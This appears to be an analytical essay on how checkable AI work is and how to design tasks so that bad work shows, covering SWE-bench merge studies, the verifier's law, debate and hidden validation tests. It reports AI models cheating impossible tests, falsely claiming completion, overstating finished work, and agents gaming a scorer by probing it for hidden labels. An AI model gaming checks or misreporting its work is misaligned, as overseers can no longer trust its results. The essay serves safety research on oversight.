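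A trial can help here because a physical result does not depend on what the reviewers believe. If the designer and the reviewers all overestimate the strength of a steel beam, the beam will still bend under load. But the same people often decide what the trial will measure. If none of them has considered whether a machine will be too loud, they are unlikely to record the noise.

### What each check can do about the five kinds

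| Why the failure escapes | What checking the content does | What a trial does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the requirement | Confirms that the proposal meets the written specification | Confirms that it works as intended, but may never create the dangerous situation |
| The harm is slow and spread thin | Can raise a suspicion, but usually cannot show how large the harm will be | Can measure the harm, given many people, enough years and an unexposed group |
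| The fault needs a rare condition | May find it in short, readable code | Almost always passes, unless the trial happens to include the condition |
| Someone or something has corrupted the measurements | Can find the tampering if the checker can follow what the maker did | Reports a false success, unless the checker has a measurement the maker cannot affect |
| The checkers share the maker's errors | Adds little, however many of them agree | Can expose the error if it affects something that people measure |

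This table excludes work that is merely expensive to check. *benchmarking real work*, a post about evaluating AI systems, calls a task fuzzy when it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because people cannot easily tell whether they have achieved it. A drug trial with 30,000 participants has a clear goal and a known method, and its main problem is cost. Cheaper labour or better tools could make such checks routine, so developers will probably be able to automate work that is expensive to check sooner than work that people do not know how to check.

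One way to tell these failures apart is to ask what ten times the budget would buy. It would pay for the drug trial. In the other cases, it would mostly buy more of the evidence that had already failed to reveal the fault, such as more hours of a fusion generator producing electricity or more readings from instruments that someone has tampered with. Leaded petrol is a mixed case, because a larger study in 1925 could have taught people something about low doses, but no budget could have produced thirty years of results by 1926.

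### Whether trial and error can reveal hidden problems

Wentworth's five original reasons for failure overlap with this list, but his 2022 essay was an argument about strategy. People in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. He argues that if this process works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive, because ordinary engineering will fix the problems. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore concentrate on the cases where it fails.

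The process fails most simply when people stop seeing the problems. Wentworth's example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers could fix the errors, but making the program fail without reporting anything is easier. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, customers have the same trouble as before, and the company gradually loses the information it needs to improve the product.

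He thinks the same thing happens in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where the reward comes from people's ratings. The training will fix some problems, but it also rewards behaviour whose faults the raters overlook, so the remaining problems are harder to see.

A commenter objected that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. A technique like human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it may still improve the odds. On this view, trial and error works to different degrees and has to work well enough to pass some threshold.

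Wentworth accepted that he was making a substantive claim about the threshold. Companies already fix whatever their customers and engineers notice, so extra research on human feedback matters only if that ordinary effort falls just short. He considered this very unlikely and put the probability that trial and error will fail to align a system with general human-level abilities close to 1. The commenter replied that even if only 5 per cent of possible futures lie near the threshold, people's work may still make the most difference in those futures. That is a good reply to Wentworth's advice about where to work, but it does not show that trial and error is likely to succeed.

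Other commenters questioned what counts as a failed process. One argued that the underlying danger is an irreversible catastrophe, since trial and error may eventually find a solution, but only after more attempts than people have. If AI systems become more capable between attempts, the problem also changes slightly with each attempt.

Another commenter argued that people can often recast a hard problem so that they can attempt it repeatedly. Their example was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows about an outcome. Researchers turned this into a puzzle about a guarded diamond, for which people can propose solutions and look for counterexamples. This puzzle inspired Roger and colleagues' vault programs, which let researchers measure whether a detection method works. Wentworth agreed that making hidden things visible is one of the main ways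 to make progress, and said this is why studying the internal workings of AI models is so valuable. However, a solution to the recast problem may not solve the original one, as the weak results on more realistic data suggest.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, considers whether extremely careful developers could start with an AI system that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step. Its author agrees with Wentworth that this would probably fail, but disagrees that failure is certain. The post groups Wentworth's reasons into three threats and roughly guesses the chance that each leads to disaster: 25 per cent for sudden jumps in ability, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about the goal. If the threats are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. If they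 tend to occur together, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent.

The author expected such a system to search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth replied that training can reward reports that look like the result of a search, but cannot reward the search directly. The author compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher cannot see understanding directly, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for essays, and each success is further evidence that the student understands.

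Wentworth answered that people who measure a substitute for what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would often do better to ignore the substitute. This seems too strong as a general rule. Doctors use blood pressure to judge whether a treatment is working because large trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Those trials could count strokes, but nobody has a comparable way to confirm an AI system's goals, so it is harder to know how much a good test result should reassure people.

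### You get what you measure

Wentworth's most fundamental reason for doubting trial and error comes from Christiano, who summarised it as "you get what you measure". We can learn by trial and error which messages persuade people like Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Even Bob's own opinion is an unreliable measure, because manipulating him into feeling sure would score as well as helping him understand.

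In this case the trial produces a clear result every time, and the measurements may be perfectly accurate, but they measure something other than what people want. Better technology then helps people achieve easily measured goals more than it helps with other goals. A critic of Wentworth pointed out that Christiano considers this much less likely than Wentworth does to make trial and error fail.

One commenter thought that society already has good defences against organisations that pursue the wrong measure. Companies lose customers, governments lose elections, and courts can intervene when an organisation does serious harm. If the organisation collapses, its members can join a better one. Another commenter doubted that this would work for a single AI system with one set of goals, since it would have no members who could disagree and leave. These defences also depend on people noticing that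 something is wrong. Leaded petrol sold well in competitive markets for more than fifty years, because drivers could hear an engine knocking but could not tell that the exhaust was harming their children.

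## What happens when AI systems are trained and judged on checkable results?

AI developers depend heavily on what they can measure, because they can use a measurement to train a model as well as test it. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program rather than a person scores the model's attempts. Developers build a training environment with a task, a workspace (such as a computer with files and tools), and a check that scores the result. Training then makes attempts that score above average more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a model can make millions of them.

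With this method, the model learns only from differences between its attempts at the same problem. If it makes eight attempts and they all fail or all pass, each one scores exactly the group's average and the model learns nothing. If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 99 per cent when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.8 per cent when *p* is 0.001. In the second case, developers would have to run about 1,000 attempts on average to get one group the model can learn from, so they usually prefer tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

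### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that anyone who can check solutions to a task can build a training environment for it. According to his *verifier's law*, how easily developers can train AI to do a task is "proportional" to how easily someone can check the result, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task trainable:

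- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Speed*: the checker needs only a few seconds for each solution.
- *Scale*: the checker can examine many solutions at once.
- *Low noise*: the score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- *Continuous reward*: the checker can rank solutions to the same problem, not just pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with side length 1. A program can quickly confirm that the 11 hexagons fit without overlapping, and the size of the outer hexagon gives a continuous score. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that proposes many solutions and keeps improving the best ones, does well on such problems. A new diet is a poor fit for this method because it can be proposed in a sentence but would take years to test for its effect on people's health.

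People can make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. This takes effort, but the same key or tests can then score any number of solutions.

Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. His evidence for the law is that AI has solved most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Wei notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. There are therefore few well-known tests of hard-to-check work for AI to fail. The conjectures that AI systems proved in Lean in 2026 are better evidence, because nobody chose them for being convenient benchmarks. But they support only the claim that AI will solve checkable problems, not the claim that AI is harder to train on other work.

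Low noise is the property that developers can most easily get wrong without noticing, because reward hacking raises the score too.

### Whether a check is enough to get the work done

*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers the related hypothesis that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can already do a task, and people can check whether it has done so, then existing training techniques can get the model to do it. "Sandbagging" means performing below one's ability, whether deliberately or not.

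His example is a computer that its owner does not know how to hack. Only someone who had broken in could make a blue banana appear on the screen, so the owner can recognise a successful hack without knowing how to do it. If the hypothesis is true, the owner can probably train a capable model to make the banana appear.

People could then find out what dangerous things a model can do, and could get useful work, such as finding and repairing security holes, from a model they do not trust. If AI tools obtained this way help people check tasks they could not check before, the hypothesis applies to those tasks too.

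The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. Carlsmith's main doubt is that training may have no success to reward. If people can do a task themselves, they can train the model to imitate them. They cannot do this for the blue banana, and if all the model's attempts fail, *p* is zero and the check gives the model nothing to learn from. A narrower hypothesis, limited to tasks people can already do, avoids this problem but is much less useful.

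The exceptions may also be hard to recognise in advance. A blue banana proves that the model can hack the computer, but a blank screen leaves open whether it can. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true and thought it deserved more research.

One commenter objected that the hypothesis is either false or true only by definition. Researchers often count a model as capable of a task if a little training gets it to do it, and under that definition the hypothesis is almost trivial. Avoiding this requires another definition of "capable", such as having the necessary knowledge, which is hard to measure separately.

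### Code that passes its tests

Software provides the best evidence about checkable work, because tests are easy to run and developers keep detailed records. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can review and merge into the main code. The popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to fix each problem, and a program runs tests to check whether the change works. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, close to the highest score possible given the benchmark's errors.

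METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared such tests with human judgement. In the first comparison, *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model could not see the tests, and its code passed them in 38 per cent of runs.

The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not work properly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four. The sample was small, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, did the judging.

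In the second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, and METR used this figure to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. If they accepted 34 per cent of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50 per cent.

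Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rate may differ for current models.

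Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and that these tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one of them.

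Clark says people at leading AI companies increasingly use AI to write the tests as well as the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the tests are then no longer independent evidence. If a model misunderstands a request, it can write code that does the wrong thing and tests that confirm it. The user still has to check whether the tests describe what they wanted.

### More code, and how much more software

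In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

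A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. To estimate how much AI contributed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes among coworkers in the same months, and found an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers cannot determine from this study how much of it AI caused.

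The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is encouraging, but the company was also checking its code differently. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Developers revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, so the revert rate can stay the same while quality falls. If 2 per cent of changes are seriously faulty and people discover 60 per cent of the faults, they will revert 1.2 per cent of all changes. They will revert the same share if 3 per cent are faulty and they discover only 40 per cent of the faults. He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but accept that their measures would miss many defects and maintenance problems.

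In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of *commits* (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of software releases by only 30 per cent.

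Their explanation is that people still have to review changes, combine them and prepare releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single step, suppose that code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally. Output is then (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. In this model, making proposals easier to produce soon adds little unless people can also check and use them more quickly.

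Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

| Measure | Change | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer (He and colleagues) | About 2.1 times as many | Whether the changes were worth making |
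| Share of changes reverted (He and colleagues) | No rise | Faults that nobody noticed, or that someone repaired with a new change |
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | Up 180 per cent | How large or useful each change was |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | Up 30 per cent | Software that companies use internally, and how much each release improved |
| Early use of new apps (Demirer and colleagues) | No rise | Improvements to existing apps, and new apps that become popular slowly |

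The two studies are compatible. A pull request comes between writing code and releasing software, so a company can double its pull requests without giving its customers twice as much software.

### When no honest solution can pass

Developers can learn how a model behaves when it can't pass its checks honestly by giving it an impossible task. For example, two tests might require the same function to return different outputs for the same input. No correct program can pass both, so a model that reports success has either tampered with the tests or made a false claim.

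*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. The figures count different behaviours, so they do not show which model is more honest. A checker can expose a false claim of completion by running the tests, unless the model has tampered with them.

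Few real tasks are impossible, but many are too hard for a particular model. Suppose a model cheats on 45 per cent of the tasks it cannot solve, and the checker never notices. If it honestly solves 98 of 100 easy tasks, it will cheat on about one of the other two, and about 1 per cent of the accepted solutions will be fake. If it honestly solves 60 of 100 hard tasks, it will cheat on 18 of the other 40, and 23 per cent of the accepted solutions will be fake. The real rate of cheating may be lower on hard tasks than on impossible ones, but a pass is still weaker evidence of an honest solution when a task is near the limit of what the model can do.

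Newer models can get better at honest work and still take shortcuts. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line work, and that it sometimes cheats, according to its system card. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Anthropic's Fable found new ideas where earlier models mostly made minor adjustments, but it also exploited loopholes in the specification, as the title indicates.

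### Work that looks better than it is

Most work has no complete set of tests. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he gave such work to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

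In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the experiments in a research paper and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without reporting this, and these tended to be difficult parts whose absence was not immediately obvious. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not.

Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, though less than he had hoped. Misleading write-ups sometimes passed review, occasionally even when the reviewer's instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Attempts that cheated often achieved less but looked better, so the reviewer's rating could be a poor measure of real progress.

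Greenblatt suspects the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader cannot distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and work that only looks finished usually takes less effort. He does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his projects. His account is one experienced user's impression, and he notes that he gives models unusually difficult tasks and leaves them working alone for long periods.

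He gave about a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year for tasks as hard to check as his own. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in areas where experts often disagree and checking the work may not be much easier than producing it.

A commenter who works at an AI company accepted Greenblatt's observations but thought the post left out some good news. The commenter wrote that current models do not scheme against their training or overseers, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit mistakes, but he was less sure that current models never work out how their training will be graded and act accordingly.

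Others disagreed about whether the problem is dishonesty or a lack of ability. If the problem also makes models less useful to paying customers, companies have a strong reason to fix it. One commenter thought a lack of ability could be more dangerous, because an honest model that cannot do difficult research may make mistakes that neither it nor its users recognise.

Another commenter, a programmer, reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed the test had already been failing. The model could have checked this easily but almost never did. So false reports also occur in work that is easy to check, although users can expose them more easily when they can run the old version of the code.

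### Whether AI is pulling ahead on checkable work

If checkable rewards drive much of AI's progress, models should improve faster on work that a program can score than on other work. METR's comparison gives weak support for this. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, models' scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores on automated tests. But the difference was much smaller, and could easily have been due to chance, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

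In the same data, some qualities that the tests did not measure improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code changes passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more cases in which a change passed without properly fixing the problem.

The Remote Labor Index provides stronger evidence of progress outside coding tests. It gives AI systems real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design and video, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. Clark (2026) reports in *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* that the best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Fast progress therefore does not require an automatic test. However, each project has a client's brief and a finished product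 that someone can inspect, unlike a new theory or advice about a company's strategy.

Pass-or-fail judgements can also hide progress. One researcher asked 12 models, released over several years, to reproduce an experiment in which two AI debaters argue about which digit an image shows. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but models had been meeting more of the researcher's 14 requirements since GPT-3.5. People who find AI's research ideas unusable year after year may be overlooking similar progress. But the researcher could write the 14 requirements because people had already done the experiment, and nobody has such a list for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

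The evidence on whether AI systems can do new research is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model that carried out the later stages of another model's training from fairly vague instructions. In a separate test, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had studied those questions rejected both results.

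The five properties on Wei's list may explain part of the difference. Researchers can measure how well a new training method works, but each experiment can take a lot of time and money, so a model cannot try millions of ideas. Small experiments may also fail to show which idea will work best at a larger scale. Conditions were better in the image-classifier contest, where each training run was short enough to repeat 200 times for every solution.

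## How can a task be designed so that bad work shows?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which the company gave AI agents a safety research problem, chosen because a program could score the results. The agents far outscored two human researchers but also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. Researchers can study a similar situation now by using a small, weak model to train a larger, stronger one. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to become much better than the weak one.

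### Performance gap recovered

Suppose the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time. The strong model is right 80 per cent of the time if researchers train it on correct labels, which is the best result they can expect. If it reaches 65 per cent after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points between 60 and 80. Its *performance gap recovered* is 5/20, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

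Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a separate workspace, a different suggested starting point and a shared forum. They sent their predictions to another computer, which returned a score. Anthropic could calculate this score because it had the correct labels, which it kept from the agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

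The 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best on that test. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of task, where the model had to judge whether solutions to mathematics or coding problems were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

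The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they set up this trial badly, and they tested only one method, so it is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models. But it shows that a score of 0.97 on small models doesn't guarantee a clear improvement on a large one.

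### How the agents gamed the score

On the mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding tasks, an agent ran the code against some tests to find out whether it worked. Both tricks produce correct labels, but neither helps with the original problem of learning from a weak teacher.

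Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring computer. If an agent changes a single prediction from "yes" to "no" and the score goes up, the correct label is "no". Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours.

The researchers detected these tricks and disqualified the entries, but none had predicted them. They had set aside some harder mathematics and coding problems to catch methods that worked only on the original ones, yet some shortcuts worked on both sets. A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

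### The August follow-up

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each team worked on one behaviour and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks.

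For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with the geometric mean, which multiplies *k* numbers together and takes the *k*th root. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore cannot make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others.

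Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents' methods beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers, but the comparison was unfair because the humans had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while each team of agents produced its best result from about 150 attempts.

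In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The tests were small, so a method failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed. The researchers acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse in ability but cannot show that the model is as capable as before.

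### Tests that the maker cannot choose or see

Writing the tests in advance exposes work that succeeds only by a standard chosen afterwards. Choosing among many measures gives a bad plan more chances to pass by luck, just as submitting it many times would. If a useless plan has a 5 per cent chance of looking successful on any one measure, it has a 64 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of 20 independent measures. Requiring the proposer to name one measure beforehand keeps the chance at 5 per cent.

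The test also has to distinguish good work from bad. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers. They excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored above 0.9, since these left little room for improvement. They also excluded those on which it scored below 0.05, because the model might lack the ability the benchmark required.

Keeping some measurements hidden exposes work that does well only on the visible test. In the August study, the agents' instructions never mentioned the hidden benchmark, and the operating system prevented them from reading it. But a hidden measurement becomes less useful each time someone uses it to choose between proposals. Chen and colleagues used theirs to select which methods to study further, so they used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour,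 for the final test. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

These methods still measure only what the designer has asked for. To expose loopholes in the request itself, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes writing more requirements than seem necessary and splitting them into two groups. The planner receives the *target goals* and produces a plan. The checker then tests the plan against the *validation goals*, which the planner has not seen.

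For example, the target goal might be hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes. The validation goals might be that nobody makes a loud noise, spending stays normal and the number of people in the house stays the same. A plan to have a courier rush over with a $200 coffee meets the target but fails validation. This failure shows that the target was badly written, and its author should rewrite it before anyone carries out a plan.

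The method has two weaknesses. People who keep adjusting the target until a plan passes are in effect designing the plan to pass validation. A clever planner that knows it will face hidden requirements can also try to guess them or treat the check as an obstacle to overcome.

### Predictions, parts and explanations

Recorded predictions expose explanations that people invent after seeing the result. In the August study, before training the model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and why it might work. The system then froze the text so the agent could not change it later.

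A recorded plan should also state how many times the maker will run the trial. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will average about 3.7 points above the method's true level. Someone who sees only the best run will mistake that difference for an improvement.

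Predictions are most informative when they would probably be wrong if the plan were bad. A prediction that a building will use less heating in May than in January doesn't help the checker judge a new heating system.

Dividing work into parts that someone can check separately exposes missing parts and frequent errors. Suppose a report contains 200 factual claims, each with its own evidence, and a checker examines 30 at random. If 20 of the claims are wrong, the checker has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 15 per cent. Checking parts separately also doesn't show whether they fit together. For example, ten departments can each submit a reasonable budget when the organisation can afford only eight of those budgets.

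If a task requires an explanation detailed enough for the user to reproduce the result, the user can detect success that didn't come from the stated method. For example, if an agent extracted the correct labels but described an ordinary training technique, anyone who followed the description would get a lower score. In the August study, a monitor compared each paper with the agent's code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the work.

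So far, people can follow these explanations. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to produce work that people can understand.

### Critics that point out errors

Christiano and Leike suggested that AI systems search for faults and people confirm them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which AI critics found more bugs in AI-written code than people working alone. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

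AI reviewers of scientific papers have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *PRISM* (2026), one AI system found 64 per cent of the critical flaws, compared with 31 per cent for individual human reviews. It invented at least 3.6 per cent of the flaws it reported, and another system invented at least 16 per cent of its own.

Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said.

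In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read, tending to accept the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an easy way to predict whether a critic will help is to check whether it is better than the judge. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further argument made no measurable difference.

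### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more adversarial method in 2018. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who may know much less than either of them decides who is right. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so the debater with the correct answer should usually win.

Debate can help people correct a mistaken belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view. Participants chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. Hearing a single AI adviser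 argue for one of the two statements did not help.

This is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong 50 per cent of the time. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could have been chance.

Judges may also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about which of two suspects had committed a crime. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers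 had kept only debates in which the changes swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure how much rhetoric matters in a typical debate.

These experiments tested finished debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model learned to play both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. If 6 of the judge's 8 votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

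Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge.

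The critic needed limits too, because when it could write as much as it liked, it learned to win almost every time with very long critiques. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that also prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless designers take such precautions.

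### Interactive proofs and rewinding

Debate also requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider what a checker can do with only one system, which may be lying. They build on *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker checker by answering its questions.

Standard interactive proofs require a precise mathematical description of the whole task, but many useful tasks involve judgements that only people can make, such as whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable. No method can efficiently check every such task, because when the overall answer depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to examine them all. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore focuses on *robust* tasks, where changing a small share of the judgements would not change the overall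 answer.

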